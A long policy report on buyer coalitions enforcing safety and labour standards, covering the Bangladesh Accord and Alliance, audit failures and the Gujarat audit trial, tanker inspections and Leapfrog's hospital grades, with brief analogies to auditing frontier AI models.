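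Workers' job satisfaction fell at first, mostly in poorly managed factories, but had recovered by the last visit. She found no harm to wages, employment or prices, and could rule out all but a small loss of productivity. The higher compliance persisted after the intensive monitoring ended, but the safety gain shrank to 0.08 standard deviations and was no longer statistically significant.

Compliance rose much more in factories whose managers met regularly with workers about production (0.36 standard deviations) than in the others (0.08). This supports Potoski and Prakash's point that some firms break rules because they lack the capacity to follow them.

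The trial also exposed a weakness in the Alliance's monitoring. Of the 36 treatment factories that had taken part by the second visit, 13 had committees that had never carried out a risk assessment, though the Alliance had recorded one for each. In a couple of cases the factory had falsified the record, and in a few others managers had done the assessment without the committee. The Alliance was therefore wrong about a basic requirement at more than a third of these factories, despite its close monitoring, regular reporting and credible threat of suspension.

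Boudreau's results do not show whether the coalition prevented another disaster like Rana Plaza. Fatal accidents are too rare for a trial of this size to detect an effect on them, and none occurred in the factories during the study. Stronger committees did not speed up building repairs, probably because the remaining repairs were expensive.

### Wages and working conditions

Bossavie, Cho and Heath (2023), in *The effects of international scrutiny on manufacturing workers*, studied the clothing industry as a whole, using six rounds of Bangladesh's national labour force survey from 2003 to 2016 and a method called triple difference. They measured the change among clothing workers after the collapse and subtracted the change among workers in other industries, to account for changes in the rest of the economy. They then made the same calculation in districts where foreign scrutiny should have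 mattered less, and subtracted that as well. Nagashima (2024), in *Does international scrutiny improve workplace safety in the manufacturing sector?*, explains that four districts, including Dhaka and Chittagong, produced most of the exports and so faced most of the pressure.

Relative to the comparison groups, clothing workers' wages in those districts rose by about 10%, and their working conditions improved by 0.80 standard deviations on an index that combined sick leave, maternity leave, written contracts, injuries, dangerous conditions and harassment. The rise in wages is surprising because, in standard theory, workers will accept less pay when a job becomes safer. Nagashima suggests that the factories had enough power over the labour market to keep wages artificially low, so they could afford to improve conditions without cutting pay.

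Not all of this can be attributed to the Accord and Alliance. The government also raised the industry's minimum monthly wage for low-skilled workers by 77% in December 2013, from 3,000 to 5,300 taka, and retailers became more reluctant to use small subcontractors. The study measures the combined effect of everything that followed the collapse.

The wage result also changed considerably between versions. In their 2020 working paper, Bossavie and colleagues compared clothing workers with a weighted mix of other industries that had followed similar trends before the collapse. They found that working conditions had improved by 0.45 standard deviations but that women's wages, after an initial rise, had fallen by about a fifth within three years. The published version uses a different design, and its wage result replaces the earlier one. Conditions improved in both versions, so that is the safer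 conclusion to rely on.

### Who paid, and who was left out

Critics argue that the brands demanded safer factories but left the factories to pay for them. The working paper supports this. Owners paid for most of the repairs themselves while buyers pressed them for lower prices. Some owners raised their workers' production targets to recover the money, and some factories closed. The Accord's clause on commercial terms was supposed to prevent this, but the two arbitrations suggest that at least some brands did not take it seriously until the unions acted. The Alliance set up a low-cost loan programme for repairs.

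Boudreau's finding that enforcement did no detectable harm to wages, jobs or productivity is only a partial reply, since running a committee costs far less than strengthening a building. The 10% rise in wages is a better reply because it suggests that, on average, workers did not pay for the improvements through lower wages, though longer hours or higher targets could still have made their jobs harder.

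A more serious limitation is that many workers were outside both programmes. Boudreau puts the two coalitions' share of the industry at 60 to 70%. But Bossavie and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2015 about 54% of the country's clothing factories were unregistered subcontractors, which took work from larger factories without dealing directly with brands. These tended to be small, so they employed less than 54% of the workforce. Industry experts generally agree that they were also more dangerous places to work. Anner (2018) observes in *Binding Power* that after two decades of voluntary programmes, workers at the lower levels of clothing supply chains still faced poor conditions and chronic violations of their rights.

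The Accord's text covered subcontractors, and brands had to include them in the published list, but a brand cannot list a factory that its supplier hides. *Five Years After Rana Plaza* (2018), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, concludes that Western brands had made the factories they covered safer, while thousands of others still needed repairs. Retailers also became reluctant to buy from factories that subcontract, which may have moved some work to safer factories but would not have helped the workers who remained in the less safe ones.

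The programmes also depended on foreign companies' willingness to continue. Workers should arguably not have to rely on Walmart or a European fashion brand to find out whether their building will stand up. The usual reply is that the government had shown itself unable or unwilling to do the job. It took more than two years to publish the rules for safety committees, against strong resistance from factory owners, and its own repair scheme lagged far behind. The foreign programmes were meant to be temporary, and the Clean Clothes Campaign describes a government body that was supposed to become a safety agency for the whole industry once they ended.

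### The successor agreements

Both coalitions continued in some form after their original terms ended. The Alliance closed on 31 December 2018, and 22 of its 29 members joined Nirapon, a new organisation with similar duties that still required safety committees and was still operating in mid-2023. The other seven did not join, which illustrates the risk that members may quietly leave any agreement with a fixed end date when it expires.

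A second Accord took effect in May 2018 and kept binding arbitration. It also specified that cases would take place in The Hague under the Permanent Court of Arbitration. In the first two cases, the parties had to decide the location and the institution after the unions filed their claims.

The current agreement, the International Accord for Health and Safety in the Textile and Garment Industry, had 300 signatories by September 2026, the highest number so far (Lawler, 2026, *300 apparel brands and retails sign the International Accord*). Membership has grown from the original 40 even though club theory predicts that strict rules will put firms off. The deaths at Rana Plaza probably made it embarrassing for a well-known brand to stay out, and the limit on contributions kept the cost modest for the largest companies.

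More signatures do not necessarily make factories safer. IndustriALL's *International Accord* (2026) noted the 300 brands but warned that the real test was still to come. Two months earlier, IANS's *Concerns raised over unpaid wages, mass layoffs, unsafe working conditions* (2026) had reported that an international human rights organisation was alarmed by widespread labour rights violations in Bangladesh's clothing industry in the first half of the year.

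## Inspections done for buyers: food audits, oil tankers and a trial in Gujarat

A buyers' coalition can punish a breach only if someone finds it and reports it truthfully. Inspections in Bangladesh sometimes failed at this, both before Rana Plaza collapsed and later under the Alliance. The Accord, by contrast, used engineers whom the factories neither chose nor paid. Food retailers, oil companies and the Indian state of Gujarat have arranged inspections in other ways, and comparing their methods helps show what makes a report accurate.

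### Food audits that suppliers paid for

A supermarket cannot visit every farm and factory behind the products it sells, so large retailers require suppliers to hold certificates from private audit firms. In 2000 a group of food companies set up the Global Food Safety Initiative, partly so that suppliers would not need a different audit for each customer. The Initiative compares private audit standards with a common benchmark but does no inspections itself. Retailers can accept a certificate under any standard it recognises. Ronald Doering, who writes on food law, counted over 500 audit firms. Nine of the largest carry out more than 200,000 audits and inspections a year, according to their industry association.

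Food plants usually pay for their own audits, as Marler Clark's *Food safety problems slip past private inspectors* points out. The Peanut Corporation of America, which supplied ingredients to dozens of food companies, paid for the audits of its plant in Blakely, Georgia. Quality Assurance Magazine's *Kellogg Scrutinizes Food Suppliers Due to Peanut Recall* reports that Kellogg required the audits and that the auditor rated the plant "superior" in both 2007 and 2008. Salmonella in the company's products then sickened at least 691 people, by the count in CIDRAP News' *Lawmakers grill food companies over use of tainted ingredients* (2009), and may have contributed to eight deaths.

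Kellogg's chief executive told Congress that the audit reports had mentioned none of the salmonella or hygiene problems that regulators later found. According to Supermarket News, Kellogg's recall cost $65 million to $70 million, so the company had a lot to lose from a bad audit. Yet it left the supplier to pay for the inspection and relied on the result.

Nestlé sent its own auditors to the same supplier and reached the opposite conclusion. It rejected the Blakely plant in 2002 because the plant had no plan to control hazards such as salmonella. In 2006 it rejected the supplier's Texas plant, where its auditors had found dozens of dead mice, according to the food safety blog barfblog's *How the hell could we know?*. Nestlé's American company had no recalls in the outbreak, although two affiliates did. The comparison is imperfect because the audits took place years apart, but Nestlé had found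 a fault directly relevant to the later outbreak.

Kellogg was still buying from Blakely six years after Nestlé had rejected it, so Nestlé's accurate inspection did not protect Kellogg's customers. Medical Xpress (2009) notes that private inspectors had no duty to tell the government about problems they found.

The president of the audit firm, the American Institute of Baking, said its inspections were tough no matter who paid for them. He also argued, in Food Engineering's *AIB claims mass media left out important information* (2009), that another auditor had given the Peanut Corporation a glowing report in 2008. If so, the problem probably went beyond one careless firm. The retailer Costco nevertheless stopped accepting the Institute's audits after the outbreak.

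Two years later, cantaloupes from Jensen Farms in Colorado caused a listeria outbreak that sickened 146 people and killed 30. The farm's distributor had asked for an audit, and the farm hired the audit firm Primus Labs, which subcontracted the work. According to CIDRAP News' *Auditor gave cantaloupe farm high marks before Listeria outbreak* (2012), a congressional committee learned that the auditor gave the farm 96% and a "superior" rating in July 2011, a few weeks before investigators connected it to the outbreak. In September, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found listeria in 13 of 39 samples from the site.

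The auditor recorded that the farm no longer disinfected the water it used to wash the fruit, which the FDA later named as one of two probable causes. This hardly affected the score, because the subcontractor deducted points for breaking FDA regulations but not for ignoring FDA guidance, and the FDA had published only draft guidance on cantaloupes. The president of Primus Labs told the committee that his firm measured clients against the industry's current baseline, and that pushing them towards best practice would make it "a rogue element".

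The FDA also named the processing equipment as a probable cause. After the 2010 audit, the subcontractor's president had advised the owners to replace their cooling machine. Partly on that advice, they bought second-hand equipment that had been used for potatoes and was hard to clean. The subcontractor then returned to grade the farm. Food Safety News' *Congress gets report on listeria investigation* notes that the committee's witnesses were not under oath, so accounts of who advised what deserve some caution.

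Retailers did not require auditors to take samples from the buildings and equipment they inspected until after these deaths. Before then, a farm could earn a high mark without anyone looking for the bacteria that the audits were supposed to keep out of food. Primus Labs told the committee that 98.7% of its audits in 2010 received a passing grade (Salon, 2012). Most of those farms may well have been safe, but a buyer could not use the grade to find the ones that weren't.

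The food safety researcher Douglas Powell and his colleagues reviewed failures of this kind in 2012. Barfblog's *Losing my religion* summarises their view that buyers should add microbial tests and their own audits, and employ people who can interpret the results. They also argue that companies that blame an auditor for an outbreak should blame themselves too.

### A randomised trial in Gujarat

*Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomised trial in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, that measured how often audits were misleading and whether paying for them differently would help. Well-known failures cannot show either. Since 1996 the state's more polluting plants have had to submit a yearly environmental audit to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Each plant hired and paid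 its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure the pollution in its wastewater and chimney gases.

Nobody involved trusted the audit results. Auditors and plant managers told the researchers that a plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000 rupees, then about $210. A thorough audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors probably never took the measurements. Some of the most reputable firms had cut back on auditing or stopped because they could not make a profit on accurate reports. The Board assumed the reports were wrong and hardly used them.

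The trial ran during 2009 and 2010 and covered 473 small and medium-sized plants, most of them in textiles. The researchers moved 233 plants, chosen at random, to a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. In the new system, they assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them from a central pool. The fee in the first year was a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a proper audit and a small profit. Staff from other institutions, usually engineering colleges, repeated the measurements from a random fifth of the auditors' visits, typically within about a week. Auditors knew their measurements might be checked. In the second year, the average fee was meant to stay the same, but the most accurate auditors earned substantially more than the others.

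Under the old system, auditors tended to report readings just within the legal limit. The table gives the share of readings for particles in chimney gases that fell between 75% and 100% of that limit.

| | Auditors' readings | Independent repeat readings |
|---|---|---|
| Plant chooses and pays the auditor | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

The repeat readings were generally much higher than the old system's audits and did not cluster below the limit. The new system removed most but not all of the false readings, since auditors still reported too many plants as just within the legal limit. Across all the pollutants studied, auditors were 80% less likely to submit a false reading, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* from J-PAL, the economists' research network.

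The researchers also measured pollution at both groups of plants about six months after the last audits. Emissions were 28% lower under the new system, mainly because the dirtiest plants had improved. The average concentration of particles fell from over 250 parts per million to under 200, against a legal limit of 150. One measure of organic pollution in wastewater fell by half.

The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat checks together, so the trial cannot separate their effects. The auditors had also volunteered for the new system, which paid them at the high end of the market. About 30% of plants in each group failed to submit an audit in 2009, and most of them were not punished. Still, the new system changed what auditors reported, even though they were privately employed and held the same certificates as before.

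A second experiment shows that more inspections are not necessarily better. The researchers hired retired officials to visit a random half of a larger group of plants more often, raising the average from 1.4 government inspections a year to 3.1. The Board sent these plants more than twice as many citations, but it did not impose significantly more of the penalties that cost money, such as closure or disconnection from electricity. In the preliminary results, pollution fell by only about half as much as in the audit trial, and the fall could have been due to chance. In terms of the compliance condition, the extra visits raised the chance of detection (d) but did little to raise the chance that anyone acts on a breach (p).

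Better audits may have worked, even though the same regulator received them, because they made the worst polluters harder for it to ignore. Duflo and colleagues suggest that the Board reserves its costly penalties for extreme polluters, and that it may already have known about most of them. Once audits were truthful, the managers of a very dirty plant could no longer buy a report that put it just inside the law, and they had some reason to expect a heavy penalty. This explanation fits the finding that the dirtiest plants improved most, although the trial didn't test it directly.

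Gujarat adopted the new system statewide in 2015. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither plants nor officials can choose them. 3ie, which funded the trial, reports that the new rules also included a fee set in advance and repeat checks by academic experts. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since issued national rules that require random assignment and forbid auditors to review their own work, which would have ruled out the arrangement at Jensen Farms. But the ministry left the method of payment to later guidelines. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out that the rules do not mention the conflict of interest that payment can create.

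### Which auditors find more violations

Who the auditor is also matters, though much less. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits of working conditions that one large audit company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. It compared audits of the same factory at different times, which removes the effect of lasting differences between factories. The average audit recorded 6.5 violations.

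| Feature of the audit | Violations recorded |
|---|---|
| The supplier or its agent pays, not the buyer | 8% fewer |
| The team includes someone who has audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| All-female team, compared with all-male | 6% more |
| Mixed team, compared with all-male | 7% more |
| The best-trained member has taken one more training course | 0.14 more per audit |

More experienced teams also recorded more violations, but each additional year of experience made less difference. Short and colleagues suggest that auditors who return to a factory look again at what they noticed last time, or become friendly with its managers. Auditors recorded only slightly more violations on surprise visits than on announced ones, and the difference could have been due to chance.

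The study counts the violations that auditors recorded and has no independent measure of what was wrong at each factory. A team that records more violations may be more thorough, or just stricter about trivial faults. The audit company said it assigned staff by language and availability, which makes it less likely that some auditors recorded more because they were sent to the worst factories.

The 8% effect of supplier payment looks small beside the results from Gujarat, where plants chose their auditors as well as paying them, and so could take their business to whoever wrote the most convenient report. The clothing and electronics brands in this study nearly always decided which factories to audit and whether the factory should pay. Letting suppliers choose the auditor may therefore do more harm than having them pay, but the two studies measured different things, so the comparison can only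 suggest this.

### Oil tankers: shared reports and separate decisions

An oil company that hires a badly run tanker risks losing its cargo and taking part of the blame for a spill. If every company inspected every tanker for itself, crews would spend much of their time showing inspectors around. The Oil Companies International Marine Forum (OCIMF) has therefore run the Ship Inspection Report Programme (SIRE) since 1993. One company inspects a ship, and others can use the report.

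*SIRE Inspections on Oil Tankers* (Grbić, Čulin and Perković, 2018) explains that the company screening the ship employs or hires the inspector. Even if the company passes the cost on to the shipowner, the owner does not choose the inspector. The inspector serves a possible buyer, so this is not quite third-party verification. But that buyer has good reason to want the truth, since its own cargo may travel on the ship.

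According to slides published by the California State Lands Commission (2014), candidate inspectors must be licensed captains or chief engineers with at least two years at sea as a senior officer on tankers. A member company must nominate them. They then take a course and a written exam, and an assessor watches them carry out an inspection before OCIMF accredits them for three years.

After the inspection, the ship's operator receives the report and can add written comments, at least under the older rules in OCIMF's *Port State Registration Information*. The report then goes into a database open to terminals, government bodies and companies that hire ships. According to the Commission's slides, the database received about 1,750 new reports a month and nearly 10,000 requests to buy one, or five to six per report. The average ship had 2.6 inspections a year.

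A tanker inspection report lists what the inspector observed, without a pass or fail grade, and each oil company decides alone whether to hire the ship. The same fault may matter more to one company than to another, depending on the cargo, the port and how much risk the company will accept. A single grade would also hide the details, as the 96% score did at Jensen Farms. And if the companies jointly declared a ship unfit, they could face legal trouble under the law on joint refusals to buy. Sharing facts avoids most of that legal risk and still gives every buyer the kind of information that Kellogg lacked about Blakely.

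SIRE's drawback is that nobody has to act on its reports. Unlike the Alliance in Bangladesh, it suspends nobody, so a shipowner can look for a less demanding customer. Losing one contract may then cost the owner little, because the resale term r remains high. Shared reports should lower r somewhat, since the next oil company will read about the same faults, but how much depends on how many customers ignore the reports.

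OCIMF replaced the programme in 2024 with SIRE 2.0, which draws up a set of questions for each ship instead of one standard questionnaire. The documents listed on OCIMF's *SIRE 2.0* page include rules for the inspector's tablet, camera and voice recorder, and guidance for companies on checking a draft report before publication. OCIMF's *SIRE 2.0 Conditions of Participation Policies and Procedures* (2023) allows a company to commission inspections only to meet its own business or safety needs, which should discourage it from producing reports merely to sell them. The new reports also include some information that the operator has declared and the inspector has not checked, which OCIMF labels as unvalidated and advises readers to use with care.

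It is harder to tell whether SIRE inspections prevent accidents. Large oil spills from tankers have become much rarer since the 1970s, but governments also required double hulls, increased shipowners' liability and stepped up their own inspections in port. Comparing inspected ships with others would not isolate the effect of inspections either, because owners who want to work for the big oil companies probably maintain their ships better anyway. SIRE is therefore good evidence that competing buyers can share inspections on a large scale, but much weaker evidence that doing so makes suppliers safer.

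### Accurate reports and official-looking ones

Gujarat's old audit system had several safeguards, but false readings were widespread because the plants chose and paid the auditors and hardly anyone checked the results. Each audit team had four members with degrees in subjects such as chemistry and environmental engineering, and had to renew its certificate every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and an audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The Board could strike off auditors for inaccurate reports and close plants that broke the rules.

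Inspectors need qualifications for difficult technical work, but qualifications do little to make them honest. Short and colleagues found no significant difference between teams with and without a postgraduate degree, but courses in practical skills, such as spotting manipulated payrolls, did help. Certificates can also be misleading. In 2012 a factory in Pakistan was certified as meeting a respected standard for working conditions, and a few weeks later a fire there killed hundreds of people, some trapped behind locked emergency exits.

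The best evidence favours having someone other than the supplier choose the inspector, paying a fee that doesn't depend on a favourable result, and having someone else repeat part of the work. Nestlé's audits and SIRE suggest that some of these safeguards are unnecessary when the inspector works for a buyer who would suffer from a missed fault. Buyers seldom suffer much from harm to third parties, so a coalition trying to prevent such harm would have more need to pay inspectors centrally and repeat some of their checks.

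Inspectors must also measure the right thing. Gujarat's auditors sampled the pollution, while the auditor at Jensen Farms graded facilities and procedures and didn't look for listeria. Reviewing an AI developer's safety documents is more like grading procedures, and testing its model's behaviour is more like sampling pollution. If AI companies could choose their auditors and pay them directly, the auditors would have the same conflict of interest that Gujarat's once had.

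Buyers could afford better inspections. In Gujarat, carrying out the audits properly cost about $400 more per plant each year, and the repeat checks added $180. Duflo and colleagues tentatively valued the reduction in pollution at about $7,275 per plant, but they could not measure precisely what the plants spent to achieve it. Testing a frontier model costs far more than sampling a chimney, but thirty buyers who rely on the same model could share one set of tests and pay a second laboratory to repeat some of them.

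## The Leapfrog Group: employers who score hospitals on safety

The Leapfrog Group, a coalition of large American employers and other buyers of health care, publishes what it learns about hospitals, so patients, insurers and journalists can see it too. Oil companies, by contrast, share tanker reports with one another and decide privately which ships to hire. The main penalty for an unsafe hospital is a bad public score, so Leapfrog's record gives some idea of what publicity can do without a credible threat to exclude anyone.

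### Why employers took an interest in hospitals

Large American companies pay for much of their workers' health care. Before 2000 they negotiated this cover without the data to compare one hospital with another, according to NYPIRG's *New York Hospitals Improve in National Quality of Care Ranking* (2026). In 1999 the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, estimated that medical errors killed about 98,000 people a year, a figure cited in *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems*. Employers founded Leapfrog the following year. They hoped to reward hospitals that made large improvements in safety, according to *Telemedicine Intervention Improves ICU Outcomes*.

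Devers and Liu (2004) list the three practices that Leapfrog first asked for. Doctors should order drugs through a computer, which can warn them about a dangerous dose or combination. Specialists should staff intensive care units. Patients who needed certain risky procedures should go to hospitals with a good record in them, which Leapfrog at first judged by how many of those procedures a hospital performed.

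One projection linked to Leapfrog was that putting specialists in every urban intensive care unit could prevent over 53,000 deaths a year. *Volume-based referral for cardiovascular procedures in the United States* cites an estimate that minimum volumes for two heart procedures would save 1,871 lives a year. Both figures assume nationwide adoption.

### From a voluntary survey to letter grades

Leapfrog has run a voluntary hospital survey since 2001. It invites general hospitals across the country to take part and publishes each hospital's results, according to The Leapfrog Group's *2013 Leapfrog Hospital Survey Results*. Leapfrog's website marks missing answers "Declined to Report".

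In 2012 Leapfrog added letter grades from A to F, which it issues twice a year. A 2026 court ruling on these grades, attached to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit's *Civil Docketing Notice* (2026), describes the method. Leapfrog combines up to 22 measures. Half the grade depends on harm to patients, such as infections and falls, and the other half on practices and equipment. Some of the data come from Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, and the rest from the survey. Until 2026, Leapfrog graded every hospital with enough data, including those that declined the survey.

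Participation has grown. Health Data Management's *Hits, Misses in Hospital Safety and Quality Scores* counts 1,437 hospitals in the 2013 survey. By spring 2026, Leapfrog was grading 2,400 participants, according to Southwick's *Leapfrog Group's legal battle over hospital report cards* (2026).

*Leapfrog Group's legal defeat underscores challenges of rating hospital quality* (Bannow, 2026) reports that employers were also going to fund Leapfrog, but that plan fell through. Most of its revenue now comes from hospitals that buy the right to advertise their scores with its logos. Insurers and others also pay for the data. Hospitals pay nothing for the survey or the grade, and they cannot switch to a more lenient grader the way a food plant could switch auditors. But Leapfrog earns more when more hospitals take part and have a good grade to advertise, which became important when hospitals sued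 it.

### Publicity in place of lost business

Leapfrog once asked its members to use their buying power. Until 2003 it recommended that they contract for some procedures, including heart bypass surgery, only with hospitals that performed enough of them. Its members insured 34 million Americans, so a small hospital could have lost a lot of work if every member had followed this advice.

California Healthline's *Hospitals* summarises a study that found limited progress over five years, partly because hospital managers doubted that Leapfrog would produce any financial incentives. *Few hospitals are close to filling Leapfrog goals* reports Devers and Liu's conclusion that public and private buyers needed to work together to create strong incentives.

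Buyers still don't seem to pay more for safety. *Map Shows the Worst States to End up in Hospital* (Castro, 2026) cites research by another employers' coalition, the Purchaser Business Group on Health, that found little or no relationship between hospitals' negotiated prices and their quality. In Seattle, health plans paid an A-rated hospital about twice a Medicare benchmark for inpatient care, and a C-rated hospital 3.5 to 4.7 times the benchmark. This evidence is indirect, because many of the buyers who paid these prices don't belong to Leapfrog. But it fits the managers' doubts, and suggests that Leapfrog's members mainly published information and left others to act on it.

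Geography probably explains much of this. Employers can credibly threaten to leave a hospital only if their workers have another one within reach. In a town with a single hospital, removing it from the company's health plan would hurt employees first. The share of spending that members can move there (m in the compliance condition) is close to zero.

Even a city with several hospitals may have only one that provides a particular service. St. Mary's Medical Center in Palm Beach County, Florida, has received mostly D grades since 2024, but it is the region's only children's hospital. In 2025 a competitor with an A grade asked to transfer patients to St. Mary's 568 times, about half of them children. An employer that dropped St. Mary's over its grade would have had to find another hospital to treat its workers' sick children.

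### How fast the practices spread

Moran and Scanlon (2013), in *Slow progress on meeting hospital safety standards*, followed hospitals that Leapfrog had targeted from 2002 to 2007. Their results, as reported in *Study* (Becker's Hospital Review), appear below with figures from later surveys.

| Practice | Hospitals meeting the standard, 2002 | 2007 | Later survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computerised drug ordering | 2.9% | 8.1% | 43% (2013) |
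| Specialists in intensive care | 14.7% | 31.4% | 47% (2015) |

Drug ordering spread by about one percentage point a year. At that rate, the remaining hospitals would have needed almost ninety more years. Specialist staffing spread about three times as fast. Many hospitals made partial progress, but the average score for drug ordering rose only from 2.57 to 2.88 on a four-point scale, where 4 meant fully meeting the standard.

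Some of this progress would have happened without Leapfrog. Devers and Liu's research covered twelve areas, five of which Leapfrog had chosen for its first regional campaigns. On average, hospitals in those five had not made significantly more progress than hospitals in the other seven. Those seven areas are the closest thing to a control group in this evidence, though Leapfrog did not choose its five at random and the study came early.

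The practices were expensive and required doctors to change how they worked. A hospital respondent called pushing physicians too hard on safety one of the "fastest ways to the CEO graveyard". According to *Leapfrog standards are hard for hospitals to meet*, many hospitals adopted cheaper alternatives or tried the practices on a small scale.

The government contributed a good deal to the later jump in drug ordering. A federal law, the Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health Act, led to payments for hospitals that adopted electronic records, and *National Trends* credits it with part of the acceleration. The 43% figure also covers only hospitals that answered Leapfrog's survey, and these were probably more interested in safety than the rest. The results in the table therefore shouldn't be credited to Leapfrog, though its campaign may have made hospitals more willing to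 take the government's money.

### Deaths and self-reported answers

Evidence that these practices save lives is weaker than the early projections implied. According to a summary of Moran and Scanlon's paper on the US government's patient safety website, nobody had shown that adopting Leapfrog's recommendations reduced deaths in hospital, although studies had linked adoption to other improvements. *Clinical impact of physician staffing transition in intensive care units* cites several studies in which intensive care patients did better once specialists took charge. But its own data, which covered switches both to and from specialist-led care, showed no significant difference in deaths.

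Leapfrog's website quotes an estimate by researchers at Johns Hopkins Medicine that patients at hospitals graded C or lower face twice the risk of a preventable death as patients at hospitals graded A. If so, the grades give patients useful information. But some relationship is to be expected, because measures of harm make up half of each grade, and the estimate doesn't show that publishing the grades made any hospital safer.

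Much of the other half depends on what hospitals report about themselves. On four of the survey's practice measures, participants scored an average of 362 out of 400 in spring 2025. Most of them may really have had good practices, but scores this close to the maximum do little to distinguish careful hospitals from careless ones.

A truthful answer can also mislead. The 2013 survey found that drug-ordering systems were still failing to warn doctors about potentially fatal errors, so a hospital could correctly report having such a system and still be unsafe. None of this evidence directly measures how often hospitals give false answers. Measuring that would require repeat checks on a random sample, like those in Gujarat.

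### The Palm Beach lawsuit

Leapfrog's survey is voluntary. Before 2024, when a hospital didn't answer, Leapfrog used the hospital's most recent score if it had one. Otherwise, on three survey measures (drug ordering, bar codes for giving medicines, and hand hygiene), it assigned the average for similar hospitals. A hospital with below-average practices could therefore get a better score by not answering, a form of free-riding on the hospitals that had done the work.

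In autumn 2024 Leapfrog began assigning hospitals without a recent score the lowest score that any participant had received on each of these measures and on intensive care staffing. The assigned scores totaled 60 points out of 400. Leapfrog also gave the four measures more weight for non-participants, 31% of the grade instead of 24%.

Five Tenet Healthcare hospitals in Palm Beach County had stopped answering the survey during the Covid-19 pandemic. They say they scored 370 out of 400 on the four measures in 2021. After the change, at least four of the five dropped to a lower grade, and all of them received Ds and Fs. They sued Leapfrog in April 2025 under Florida's law against unfair and deceptive trade practices.

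Judge Donald Middlebrooks held a trial in January 2026 and ruled for the hospitals in March. He found that Leapfrog had designed the low scores to force hospitals to take part in its survey while telling the public that the grades reflected safety. In an email, a member of Leapfrog's expert panel had called the method a "backdoor approach to penalizing nonparticipation". A marketing professor testified that a reader needed 23 clicks to reach the footnote explaining the assigned scores. Only about 3% of visitors to the five hospitals' pages opened the document describing the method.

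Leapfrog's chief executive, Leah Binder, disputes much of this. In *Statement from Leapfrog President and CEO Leah Binder*, she argues that the trial focused on one detail that probably hadn't changed the hospitals' grades, and ignored evidence that the hospitals were harming patients. The Leapfrog Group says that in spring 2025 over 400 hospitals declined the survey and still got better grades than these five. Stet News' *Tenet’s 5-star court victory belies 1-star federal ratings* (2026) contrasts the verdict with the hospitals' poor official ratings. At the trial, Leapfrog's expert found that the grades would have stayed poor without the four assigned scores, but the hospitals' expert disagreed. Middlebrooks said the evidence did not settle the question, but held that the grades were deceptive either way. He and Binder may both be right, because the grades could have misled the public even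 if the hospitals are unsafe.

The order bars Leapfrog from grading the five hospitals by this method or lowering their grades because they withheld data. Leapfrog went further than the order required and stopped grading any hospital that did not participate. Mayer (2026), in *Federal judge denies Leapfrog Group's appeal of decision on hospital safety grades*, reports that about 450 hospitals went ungraded in May, and that in June Middlebrooks rejected Leapfrog's challenge to his decision.

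The Leapfrog Group (2026) announced in September that it had filed its opening brief with the federal appeals court. Leapfrog argues that its grades are opinions protected by the First Amendment (Mayer, 2026, *Leapfrog appeals judge's ruling for South Florida hospitals over safety grades*). Law360's *Media Backs Hospital Ratings Co. in 1st Amendment Dispute* reports that large news organisations support it. The appeal remains open, and the final brief is due on 18 December 2026 (U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, 2026, *Scheduling Order*).

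Leapfrog faces a second case, which Florida's attorney general filed against both the organisation and Binder in November 2026. The main allegation, as summarised by Gay (2026) in *Florida sues hospital rating group over allegedly misleading safety grades*, is that Leapfrog gave hospitals the lowest possible scores without any supporting data because they had declined its survey. LaPointe (2026), in *Florida AG sues Leapfrog over ‘bogus’ hospital grades*, describes growing scrutiny of Leapfrog's methods.

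### What public scores can do

The lawsuit produced some of the best evidence that public grades hurt hospitals. Ambulance crews usually decide where to take a patient, while walk-in emergency patients choose for themselves. At West Boca Medical Center, walk-in visits fell by about 15% from 2024 to 2025, while ambulance arrivals fell by 3%. At Delray Medical Center, walk-ins fell by 7 to 8%, while ambulance arrivals rose by about 6%. These figures come from hospital executives trying to prove that the grades had harmed them, and something else may have kept walk-in patients away. But the larger drop in walk-ins is what one would expect if people read the grades and went elsewhere.

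Publicity therefore reached customers whom Leapfrog's members did not control, and it got more hospitals to answer the survey. The share taking part rose from 64% in 2023 to 73% before the 2024 change, and to 79% after it. The rise before the change suggests that the penalty was not the only cause. Participation has also held up since Leapfrog stopped assigning low scores. In autumn 2026 Leapfrog listed 447 hospitals, about 16% of the total, as "Grade Not Assigned". A hospital avoids this label if it answered either the 2025 or the 2026 survey, so it is too early to tell how many will stop taking part now that they no longer get an F for not answering.

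It is much less clear that hospitals became safer. Middlebrooks found no evidence that penalising non-participants had improved safety. Binder credits Leapfrog with making openness "just part of the job" for hospitals, and Leapfrog's spring 2026 report noted fewer infections. Years earlier, though, she complained in Relias Media's *Most hospitals not meeting safety goals, Leapfrog says* that progress was "moving too slowly". A hospital under pressure can also fight its score. The Palm Beach hospitals asked for $10.5 million in legal fees, although Binder said completing the survey took two weeks of staff time.

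A coalition that published scores for AI models would face the same problem with providers that refused to answer. If it gave them an average score, the worst providers would have a reason not to answer, but an invented low score could bring a lawsuit like the one Leapfrog faced. It would be safer to report that a provider declined to answer, and buyers could then choose not to buy from it. They would need another supplier, though, which may be as hard to find among a few frontier model providers as among local hospitals.

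The patients who avoided West Boca also feared for their own lives, so their reaction is weak evidence of how a bank would respond to a score that measured danger to strangers.

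## The Amazon soy moratorium: traders who refused to buy

The Amazon soy moratorium was an agreement among grain traders in Brazil not to buy soybeans grown on newly cleared rainforest. The traders turned farmers away themselves, whereas Leapfrog's members mostly left others to act on hospitals' scores. The harm the traders were trying to prevent was almost entirely external, because soy from cleared land is as good to eat as any other. The agreement lasted almost twenty years before its largest members left.

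### How the agreement began

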